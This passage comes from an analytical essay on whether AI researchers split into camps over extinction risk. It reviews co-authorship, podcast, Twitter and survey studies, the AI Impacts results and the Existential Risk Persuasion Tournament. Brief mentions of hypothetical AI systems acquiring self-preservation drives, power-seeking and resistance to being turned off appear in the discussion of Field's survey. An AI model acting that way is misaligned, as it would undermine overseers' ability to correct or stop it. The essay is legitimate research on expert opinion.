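The distances between authors are also weaker evidence of a split than they seem. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are shuffled. But the figure for pairs of ethics authors is only 15.0%, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be connected within five steps to a safety author than to another ethics author. Pairs of safety authors are the most closely connected, at 23.6%. Within seven steps, cross-field pairs differ from the average for same-field pairs by only one percentage point, which could be chance.

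The study pools all six years, which is its main limitation for showing what changed in 2023. The division could have been widening, narrowing or staying the same. Roytburg and Miller's 2026 conference version shows the number of papers rising from 510 in 2020 to 1,181 in 2023 and 1,871 in 2024, so about two-thirds of the collection dates from 2023 or later. Comparing 2020–2022 with 2023–2025 would help to show how the division changed, if it did, and the published data should make that fairly easy.

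Even a widening gap between safety and ethics papers wouldn't show that opinion on extinction had split. The safety keywords include "jailbreaking", "prompt injection" and "testing", and a researcher can work on all of these while dismissing the extinction warnings. Skeptics like LeCun have no category of their own. Researchers in most sciences write mainly with others in their specialty, which doesn't make the specialties hostile camps.

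The study suggests that one condition for group polarization is partly met. Someone who works only with safety researchers probably hears more arguments for taking extinction seriously than someone who works only with ethics researchers. But co-authors are only a few of the people a researcher hears from, and both groups can read the same papers and news.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Long interviews can show whether two people disagree, which co-authorship can't. The Lex Fridman podcast has hundreds of them, many with well-known people in AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026, revised September 2026) analyses episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026.

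Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then picked out the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one. A third model compared the two versions and made the final decision. The models also labelled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. Of the 209 conclusions about extinction risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 were pessimistic and 16 were neutral.

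The researchers next paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic and had the models judge whether one person could consistently hold both. The models judged 82% of the pairs on extinction risk to be contradictory, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. For example, an optimist who expects AI to create new jobs and a pessimist who expects it to increase inequality could both be right.

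For each contradiction, the models then looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

| | Extinction risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic conclusions | 87 | 66 | 36 |
| Pessimistic conclusions | 106 | 36 | 29 |
| Neutral conclusions | 16 | 18 | 33 |
| Opposed pairs that contradict each other | 82% | 37% | 26% |
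| Root disagreements about causes | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| About forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| About current or past facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| About values | 11% | 7% | 30% |
| About definitions | 4% | 0% | 10% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements on extinction risk were about causes and forecasts. Facts made up 39% of the premises in these arguments but only 19% of the root disagreements, so the two sides mostly accept each other's account of the present. Forecasts made up 11% of the premises and 26% of the root disagreements. *AI discourse analyzed*, an informal analysis of essays about the future of AI, similarly listed the pace and nature of progress first among the disagreements.

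For example, the models identified seven disagreements between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a guest who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both agree that extinction would be bad. The models traced their disagreements to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop a rogue one, and whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies is relevant to a danger that allows no second chance.

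The method could miss disagreements about values if podcast guests leave those values unspoken. Koçak and colleagues tried to allow for this by having the models fill in unstated premises, and the models inferred 42.5% of the value judgements in the data. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. Their check did not cover the models' later judgements about which conclusions contradict each other, and the 82% figure depends on those judgements being accurate.

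The lack of neutral conclusions is weaker evidence of two camps than it appears, because the choice of guests could easily produce it. Podcast hosts, like journalists, tend to pick people with strong opinions. Even if 90% of AI researchers were unsure, a host who mostly invited the other 10% would record very few neutral conclusions. Koçak and colleagues chose this podcast partly because its guests hold such different views, which suits a study of why people disagree but not an estimate of how many do.

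The labels also hide degrees of opinion. Sorting every conclusion into optimistic, neutral or pessimistic puts mild concern in the same category as certainty of doom, which may make the middle look emptier than it is. The researchers counted conclusions, and one guest can supply several. They also discarded 40 pairs on extinction risk because the optimistic and pessimistic conclusions came from the same person, so at least a few guests had given reasons for both.

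Across all topics, the odds that a conclusion was pessimistic were about 1.5 times as high after ChatGPT's release as before it, but no single topic showed a clear shift once the researchers corrected for testing 23 of them. The guests also changed from year to year, so Fridman may have invited more worried people, or the same kinds of people may have become more worried. Neither would show that the two sides had moved apart.

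The podcast study suggests that the dispute could narrow over time, because new evidence can help settle disagreements about how fast AI will improve, though it may do little to settle disagreements about values. The prominent figures should therefore have moved closer together as AI systems improved after 2023, if they interpreted the improvements in the same way. LeCun and Ng hardly changed their views, which suggests that they interpreted the improvements differently from the others or that something besides evidence kept them from changing. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about causes and forecasts could become conflicts of identity, which would be much harder to resolve.

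### Who talks to whom online

There doesn't seem to be a good study that measures echo chambers in the AI risk dispute, but research on climate change shows what one would involve. *Quantifying the structure of controversial discussions with unsupervised methods* (2022) examined who retweeted whom in Twitter conversations about the climate during 2019. For each leading account, the researchers identified the other sources its audience retweeted, then measured how much these sets overlapped between leading accounts.

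The overlaps fell into two clusters. Audiences of accounts with similar views on climate change shared many more sources than audiences of accounts with opposite views. The two echo chambers lasted all year, although most of their members changed from week to week. Polarization fell significantly around the climate strikes of September 2019, even as more skeptics took part. A burst of publicity can apparently bring more opponents into a conversation without dividing it further.

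Researchers could apply the same method to AI by taking the accounts that retweeted Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng, finding which other sources those accounts retweeted, and comparing the overlap before and after the spring of 2023. But a study of retweets alone would exaggerate how isolated people are, because they see a wider range of opinion than they pass on. *Retweets Amplify the Echo Chamber Effect* (2022) compared the accounts that Twitter users follow with the ones they retweet, and found echo chambers in both but stronger ones in the retweets.

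The closest existing work on AI is Jess and Bayhan's *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024). They collected tweets about ChatGPT and large language models from 15 March to 12 April 2023, roughly two weeks on either side of the pause letter's release. Their network linked accounts that replied to, retweeted or mentioned one another.

The letter seems to have had little lasting effect on this conversation. Use of the words "risk", "danger" and "harm" jumped on 28 March, largely because people retweeted a few influential accounts, and returned to normal the next day. The tweets stayed slightly positive in tone throughout, with a daily average between 0.02 and 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1.

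Tone is a poor guide to opinion, because someone can support or oppose a pause cheerfully or angrily. The software also had trouble measuring tone. Jess and Bayhan used two programs, which scored one tweet about Italy's ban on ChatGPT at 0.05 (nearly neutral) and −0.68 (strongly negative).

They also followed chains of interactions forward in time to see how far the influence of Musk and of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, might have spread. Chains from Musk reached 799 of the network's 1,323 accounts, and chains from Altman reached 708. These were mostly the same accounts, and most of the overlap had formed by 25 March, before the letter became widely known.

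Musk and Altman reached the same people, but that doesn't rule out echo chambers. A chain of replies and mentions doesn't show that anyone at the far end agreed with either man, or even read him. The two also didn't represent opposite sides on extinction risk, as Musk signed the pause letter and Altman signed the extinction statement two months later. To test for separate camps, the researchers would have needed to compare one of them with someone like LeCun. Repeating the work is now harder, because Twitter has ended the free access to its data that academics had at the time.

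Stanusch and Rogers (2026), in *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, used Twitter and LinkedIn posts to examine how the AI industry pictured the technology, and which issues it raised, when OpenAI fired Altman and then took him back. An analysis of what people in the industry wrote about wouldn't show whether supporters and critics of the extinction warnings were listening to each other.

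The evidence is better for one community that was already worried, LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. *From Paperclips to Bombs* covers 884 posts about AI risk on the forum from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. Its classification program compared each post with example sentences that described either abstract dangers, such as tiny robots taking the Earth apart to make paperclips, or tangible ones, such as people tricking ChatGPT into producing harmful content. Human readers checked a sample of 40 posts.

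Posts on the forum shifted clearly towards tangible risks after ChatGPT came out, and a little further after GPT-4. Most authors wrote about risks from both current systems and the distant future, so the forum didn't split into one camp for each. This looks like a community responding together to new evidence. But the study measured what people wrote about, not how worried they were, so it can't rule out group polarization. Authors who covered both kinds of risk could still have grown more certain of catastrophe.

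## Surveys of AI researchers before and after the surge

Posts, papers and interviews rarely show how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for that probability in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in October 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement. These two surveys are the closest thing we have to a before-and-after test of the surge's effect on researchers' opinions.

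### How AI Impacts ran its surveys

In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. For the next survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues gathered names from six venues instead of two, emailed about 20,000 people and offered them $50 each to take part. Of those they reached, 2,778 people, or 15%, responded.

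Each respondent answered a random selection of the questions. Nearly everyone got one of several versions of a question about extinction. The most general version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That version got 149 answers in 2022 and 1,321 in 2023.

The wider invitation list probably explains little of any difference between the years. It could distort the comparison if researchers at the four added venues had different views, but where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

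### Estimates of extinction risk hardly moved

| Question | Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar from future AI advances | Median | 5% | 5% |
| | Mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| | Standard deviation | 22.1 points | 23 points |
| | Interquartile range | 19 points | 19 points |
| Extinction or similar because people can't control AI | Median | 10% | 10% |
| | Mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |
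| | Standard deviation | 26.2 points | 26 points |
| | Interquartile range | 29 points | 29 points |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome of human-level AI | Mean | 14% | 9% |
| | Share giving at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | Year with a 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines able to take over every occupation | Year with a 50% chance | 2164 | 2116 |

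The interquartile range is the distance between the answers a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the list. On the general question it stayed the same, as did the median, and the mean rose by half a point. Because only 149 people answered in 2022, a larger change could be hidden by chance. The standard error of the difference between the two means is

√(22.1²/149 + 23²/1,321) ≈ 1.9 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the half-point rise, so it runs from about −3 to +4 points.

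The mean would rise by 4 points, a quarter of its original value, if 8% of researchers went from 5% to 55% and nobody else changed their mind. The surveys therefore can't rule out conversions like Hinton's among that many researchers, but they are strong evidence against a field-wide shift. If every researcher had doubled their estimated odds of extinction, the mean would have risen by roughly 6 or 7 points, assuming the initial answers were spread much like those in the surveys.

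The mean answer to the question about people's inability to control AI fell by 1.1 points. If different people answered the two questions in both years, we can combine the results, which gives an average change close to zero and a slightly narrower interval of roughly −3 to +3 points.

We know less precisely how the spread changed. The standard deviation on the general question rose by 0.9 points, but a few very high answers can move it a lot. If the answers had a kurtosis of about 5 (a bell curve has 3), the interval for the change runs from about −3 to +5 points, so researchers could have moved slightly closer together or further apart. If many had moved towards the two ends of the scale, the standard deviation should have risen by more than this.

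AI Impacts surveyed different people each time, so individual opinions may have changed more than these figures show. If as many researchers became more worried as became less worried, the overall distribution could look the same. The 2023 survey also came less than five months after the extinction statement, so it would have missed any change that took longer.

In AI Impacts' first survey of AI researchers, in 2016, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The median for that question was the same in 2022 and 2023. When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, newspapers ran headlines about researchers who saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, but that figure predated the surge.

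### A long tail rather than two camps

On the general question, the mean is more than three times the median, so most respondents gave low numbers and a minority gave very high ones. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 individual answers from 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%.

The answers had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points, which is a lot of disagreement but well short of the maximum. The largest possible standard deviation for that mean is √(16.2 × 83.8), or about 37 points, which would require everyone to answer either 0% or 100%. The published summaries don't include a test for two peaks, but the individual answers are public, so anyone could run one. The dip test would be a better choice than the bimodality coefficient, because lopsided answers like these can produce a high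 coefficient even when there is only one peak.

Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, and their answers converged strongly, with a mean of 10.2% and a standard deviation of only 4.6 points. The standard deviation was smaller among the newer half of the models (3.4 points) than among the older half (5.5). Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which may include reports of AI Impacts' own surveys. Their agreement therefore adds very little evidence about the risk itself.

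### Forecasts of human-level AI did move

Respondents changed their forecasts of when AI will match people, which suggests that their steady answers on extinction aren't just a stock figure they repeat whatever happens. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the date was 2047, 13 years earlier. Between 2016 and 2022 it had moved by only one year. Respondents also gave earlier dates for 21 of 32 narrower tasks and later dates for the other 11.

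The size of the 13-year shift depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's three estimates and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). The wording of the question also makes a big difference. Respondents who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates implied 34 years. But even 34 years is sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so the shift towards earlier dates looks solid.

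Researchers had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime, which were direct evidence of how fast AI was improving but much weaker evidence about whether a more capable system would be dangerous. The general question about extinction also has no deadline, so someone who expects human-level AI 13 years sooner can consistently keep the same estimate. Learning from shared evidence therefore explains this combination of results well. Copying may have contributed to the earlier dates, since Hinton and others were publicly shortening their own forecasts that spring, but it would be odd for researchers to copy Hinton's dates and ignore his warning.

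The forecasts also moved without clearly converging. One of Grace and colleagues' graphs has a narrower band around the 2023 forecast, but they explain that this comes from the larger sample and doesn't mean that respondents agreed more.

Answers to some other questions were even steadier than those on extinction. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents assessed the argument that AI could speed up its own development and cause an explosion of technological progress. The median respondent each year gave it a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct.

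### Fewer extreme answers about the long run

In another question, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist one day, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

The fall of 5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. It would be about four standard errors even if the answers were as widely spread as those to the question about losing control of AI. A lower mean with the same median suggests that fewer people gave very high numbers. Grace and colleagues also found that people gave slightly less weight to extremely good outcomes. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the 2023 means as 23% for an extremely good outcome, 29% for a good one, 21% for a neutral one and 18% for a bad one.

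It is unclear why this mean fell when the means for extinction didn't. The wider sample may be part of the reason. But a cascade of worry should have raised the mean, and polarization should have made extreme answers more common, when in fact they became less common.

### Disagreement that doesn't follow the two public sides

About seven months after the pause letter, Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents were divided, with 35% preferring slower progress, 38% faster progress and 27% the current speed. But only 5% wanted much slower progress and 16% much faster. Most chose one of the three middle options, which is a poor fit for two hostile camps.

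Optimists and pessimists also overlapped in the outcomes they considered possible. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes of human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Nearly two-thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremes. A researcher who thinks AI will probably go very well but has a 5% chance of ending in disaster could partly agree with both Hinton and LeCun.

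Respondents showed little sign of dividing by employer. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both universities and industry. It was 10% among people who had taken their first degree in Asia. Among respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, it was 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. This could mean that thinking about the subject makes people more worried, or that worried people think about it more.

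One table in the paper suggests a much wider gap. It shows 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject giving more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That figure must be wrong, because another table gives the same group's median as 5%.

Most respondents didn't feel very far from their colleagues about timing. Grace and colleagues asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would arrive, and 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". The survey did not ask the same question about extinction, where respondents might well feel further apart.

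But 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. They may have had the general public in mind, since the question didn't specify whose concerns. In the whole survey, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so at least one respondent in eight presumably held both views.

### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

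Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was invited to take part in the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, because almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

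Dietterich's point about assuming human-level AI applies to the question with five long-run outcomes but not to the questions specifically about extinction, because a researcher who thinks human-level AI is impossible can answer 0% to those.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", pointed out that the survey had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to respond than junior ones.

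Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts adds that people often claimed nobody working in AI was worried, which would have been strongly reassuring if true. Grace accepts that researchers' forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable. She also accepts that some respondents may have been thinking of outcomes other than literal extinction, so headlines about AI "wiping out humanity" can mislead.

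The wording probably affects how high the answers are. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates estimated the extinction risk from AI to be nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI researchers may be less suggestible, and Grace argues that someone who meant 0.0001% would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. But the wording was the same in 2022 and 2023, so even if it inflated the answers, it is unlikely to have hidden a large change between the two years.

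The same reasoning helps with the 85% who didn't respond. Worried researchers may have been keener to take part, although the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite concern, that such surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential.

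Either kind of bias would distort the comparison only if it changed between the surveys. It might have changed, because extinction had become a familiar and contentious topic by October 2023. If more skeptics declined to take part, as Dietterich did, the 2023 mean would have been too high. Since the mean barely rose, worry among all researchers might then have fallen a little. If the publicity instead attracted more skeptics, their answers could have hidden a real increase in worry.

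### Two clusters of beliefs

The best evidence for two camps among researchers comes from a much smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). It collected answers from 111 people, about 10% of those invited. Most invitations went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

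Field found two groups of linked beliefs and describes them as distinct worldviews. In the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a badly behaved system. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

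Field's clusters are groups of statements rather than people. Correlated answers are evidence of sorting, but they don't show that opinion has two peaks. Taller people tend to weigh more, for example, yet adults don't divide into a tall, heavy camp and a short, light one. Similarly, if researchers' overall worry followed a bell curve and each answer partly reflected it, the answers would be linked as Field found, even with most researchers near the middle.

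The links between answers are also fairly weak. For example, agreement that human-level AI is too far away to worry about correlated at 0.33 with agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, so one answer accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other.

Responses to the statement "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" had a standard deviation of 1.19. It would have been 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, and about 1.41 if equal numbers had picked each of the five options. None of Field's nine statements reached 1.41. The pace question in the AI Impacts survey had a similar standard deviation, about 1.15, if we number its five options in the same way.

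These figures rule out a complete split but not a milder one. If half the respondents had picked 2 and half had picked 4, the standard deviation would be only 1, despite two clear peaks. The number of people who picked each option would show whether opinion split this way, but the paper gives only averages, standard deviations and the share who agreed.

The clearest division in Field's data is between safety researchers and everyone else.

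| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce human-level AI or better | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. They are a distinct group, but too small and too closely connected to represent safety research in general. Their answers differed so much from everyone else's that they may also have produced part of the correlation between beliefs.

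All three groups agreed on average that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, as did 77% of all respondents. But 43% of respondents thought those risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since someone can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to work on it.

### The reading experiment

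Field also tested whether reading about AI risk changed people's minds. Participants rated the statements before and after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. One, by Stuart Russell, explained why it is hard to give an AI system the right objective. Another was Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, and a third was an extract from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction, served as a comparison.

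People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Field suggests they may have been defensive or found it hard to update their beliefs.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people reached the second set of ratings, or about 22 for each text. If their ratings before and after correlated at 0.8, any effect smaller than about half a point on the five-point scale would be hard to detect. An excerpt that takes less than five minutes to read is also unlikely to change a researcher's mind about a subject they have heard about for more than a year.

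Many respondents did have gaps in their knowledge. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or recognised only the name. The term refers to the main reply to LeCun, that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek power. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Field thinks some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. Skeptics may also see little reason to learn the terms.

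### What researchers worry about most

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London surveyed people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses. The team argues that asking for the probability of extinction hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. It therefore asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories.

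Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, and smaller numbers mentioned advanced AI, disempowerment or safety in general. Even if we count these last groups as related to extinction, the total is at most 12%.

This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone who puts extinction risk at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which is happening now and is much more likely to affect them. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the eleven scenarios it asked about. Both surveys suggest that most researchers see extinction as a real possibility but not their most pressing concern.

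Each person named a single worry in response to the open question, so the answers can't show how seriously they took the others. If every respondent had considered extinction the second most important danger, the result could still have been 3%. O’Donovan and colleagues have no comparable survey from before 2023 either, so their results can't show whether more or fewer researchers worried about extinction after the surge.

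Each team has criticised the other's methods. AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%, against 15% for its own, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The two figures for the UCL survey differ because they count responses differently. Of the 99,516 people the UCL team invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%) and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3%). The UCL team offered no payment and made less effort to measure how non-respondents differed, so AI Impacts probably has the more representative sample, though a smaller one.

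Researchers' worries in the UCL survey were only loosely related to their expectations of AI. In the survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5% of those who thought it inevitable and 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry of 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. These differences are in the direction that sorting into camps would produce, but the great majority of both groups gave some other answer.

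Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) looked for groups of people directly. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists about AI's risks and benefits, then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. O’Donovan and colleagues summarise the results:

| Profile | Share of AI scientists |
|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% |
| Positive | 20.6% |
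| Skeptical | 9.5% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% |

The ambivalent scientists, who saw both high risks and high benefits, were the largest group. The positive and skeptical groups together made up only 30%, whereas a split into enthusiasts and critics would have put most people in those two groups. The method will produce groups even when opinions vary smoothly, so we shouldn't take the exact boundaries too seriously. The survey covered AI's risks in general, so some of the ambivalent scientists may have been thinking about bias or unemployment.

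### Has anyone repeated the test?

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but doesn't seem to have published the results. AlexChalk asked for newer figures in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), and Grace wrote there in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. Kauk was still using the 2023 answers to represent human experts in November 2026. The public record of comparable researchers answering the same question therefore seems to end in October 2023.

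AAAI surveyed 475 of its members, and 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. In Field's survey, 42% thought such systems were too far away to be worth worrying about. These opinions may have changed a lot since then, because AI has improved enormously, removing much of the reason for calm among people who thought human-level AI was distant.

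One recent survey suggests a shift. Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% preferred slower progress. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 question covered AI progress in general and didn't offer stopping as an option. Researchers may also want a slowdown because of jobs, security or the concentration of power, so a majority in favour could include many people whose estimate of extinction risk is still 5%.

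## What happened when opposed people discussed the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice had people who were worried about AI risk and people who weren't argue for weeks. AI Impacts surveyed different people each year, and Field's respondents read a short text alone, so neither could show the effect of such arguments. Organisers of two public events, a debate in Toronto in 2023 and a talk at Harvard in 2026, also recorded the audience's views before and after.

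### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about events such as foreign elections. About 30 of the experts answered as specialists in AI. The institute published the results in July 2023, but the forecasting ended a month before ChatGPT's release, so the disagreements predate the surge.

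Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts privately. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next they joined mixed teams, and finally they saw other teams' predictions. They could revise their forecasts at every stage. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the institute paid the winners.

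The institute also promised bonuses for accurate short-run forecasts, but this wasn't practical for forecasts about 2100. For long-run questions, it instead rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. That could have encouraged people to guess the conventional view, so the institute also asked for their own beliefs without a reward, and mostly reports those.

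In the tournament, extinction meant a human population below 5,000. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median was 12% among experts and 2.13% among superforecasters.

In their private forecasts at the start, the AI experts said 6% and the superforecasters 0.5%. The gap shrank by about half, from 5.5 points to 2.6. But both groups became less worried, and the superforecasters moved slightly further from the experts' original position.

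When two estimates fall together, the gap in percentage points can shrink without the two people agreeing any more than before. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 6% and another at 0.5%, and each halves their odds after reading the same reassuring report. Their estimates fall to 3.1% and 0.25%. The gap has fallen from 5.5 points to 2.8, but the first person still thinks extinction is about 12 times as likely as the second does. In the tournament the ratio fell from 12 to 8, so the estimates converged somewhat, but much less than they appear to when the gap is measured in points.

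Some of the convergence may have come from people leaving. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. In a hypothetical group of five experts who forecast 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, the median falls from 6% to 3% if the two most worried leave, although nobody has changed their mind. Karger thinks the people who left wouldn't have changed their forecasts much, but he calls the dropout a big problem for measuring changes in belief and doesn't put much weight on the convergence. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other.

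### Why the tournament changed so few minds

Several participants blamed the format. They argued in written comments, and one recalled that he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, according to his account in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. He wanted to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes. After that, the problem seemed more solvable to the other person.

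Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, found their quality very uneven. In some exchanges, an expert would base a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion. They made no progress because the expert was asking for deference and the superforecaster wanted evidence. In other exchanges, someone pointed out a fact that the other person had forgotten, and that person updated their view.

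Karger and colleagues also suggest a psychological explanation: participants may have mostly looked for evidence that they were right. If they had carefully weighed the same evidence, their views should have moved closer together over four months. This bias would be stronger in forecasts for distant dates, because nobody will be around to confront the forecasters with the result. As support, the researchers report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

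That overestimate could also come from the experts' social circles. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, where the risk of extinction from AI is a common topic, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Someone whose friends are mostly worried may misjudge how worried other people are. The superforecasters were much better at predicting one another's answers, but they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together, so this doesn't show that they were better judges of AI.

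Despite their different estimates, the groups agreed about what deserved more work. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried participants

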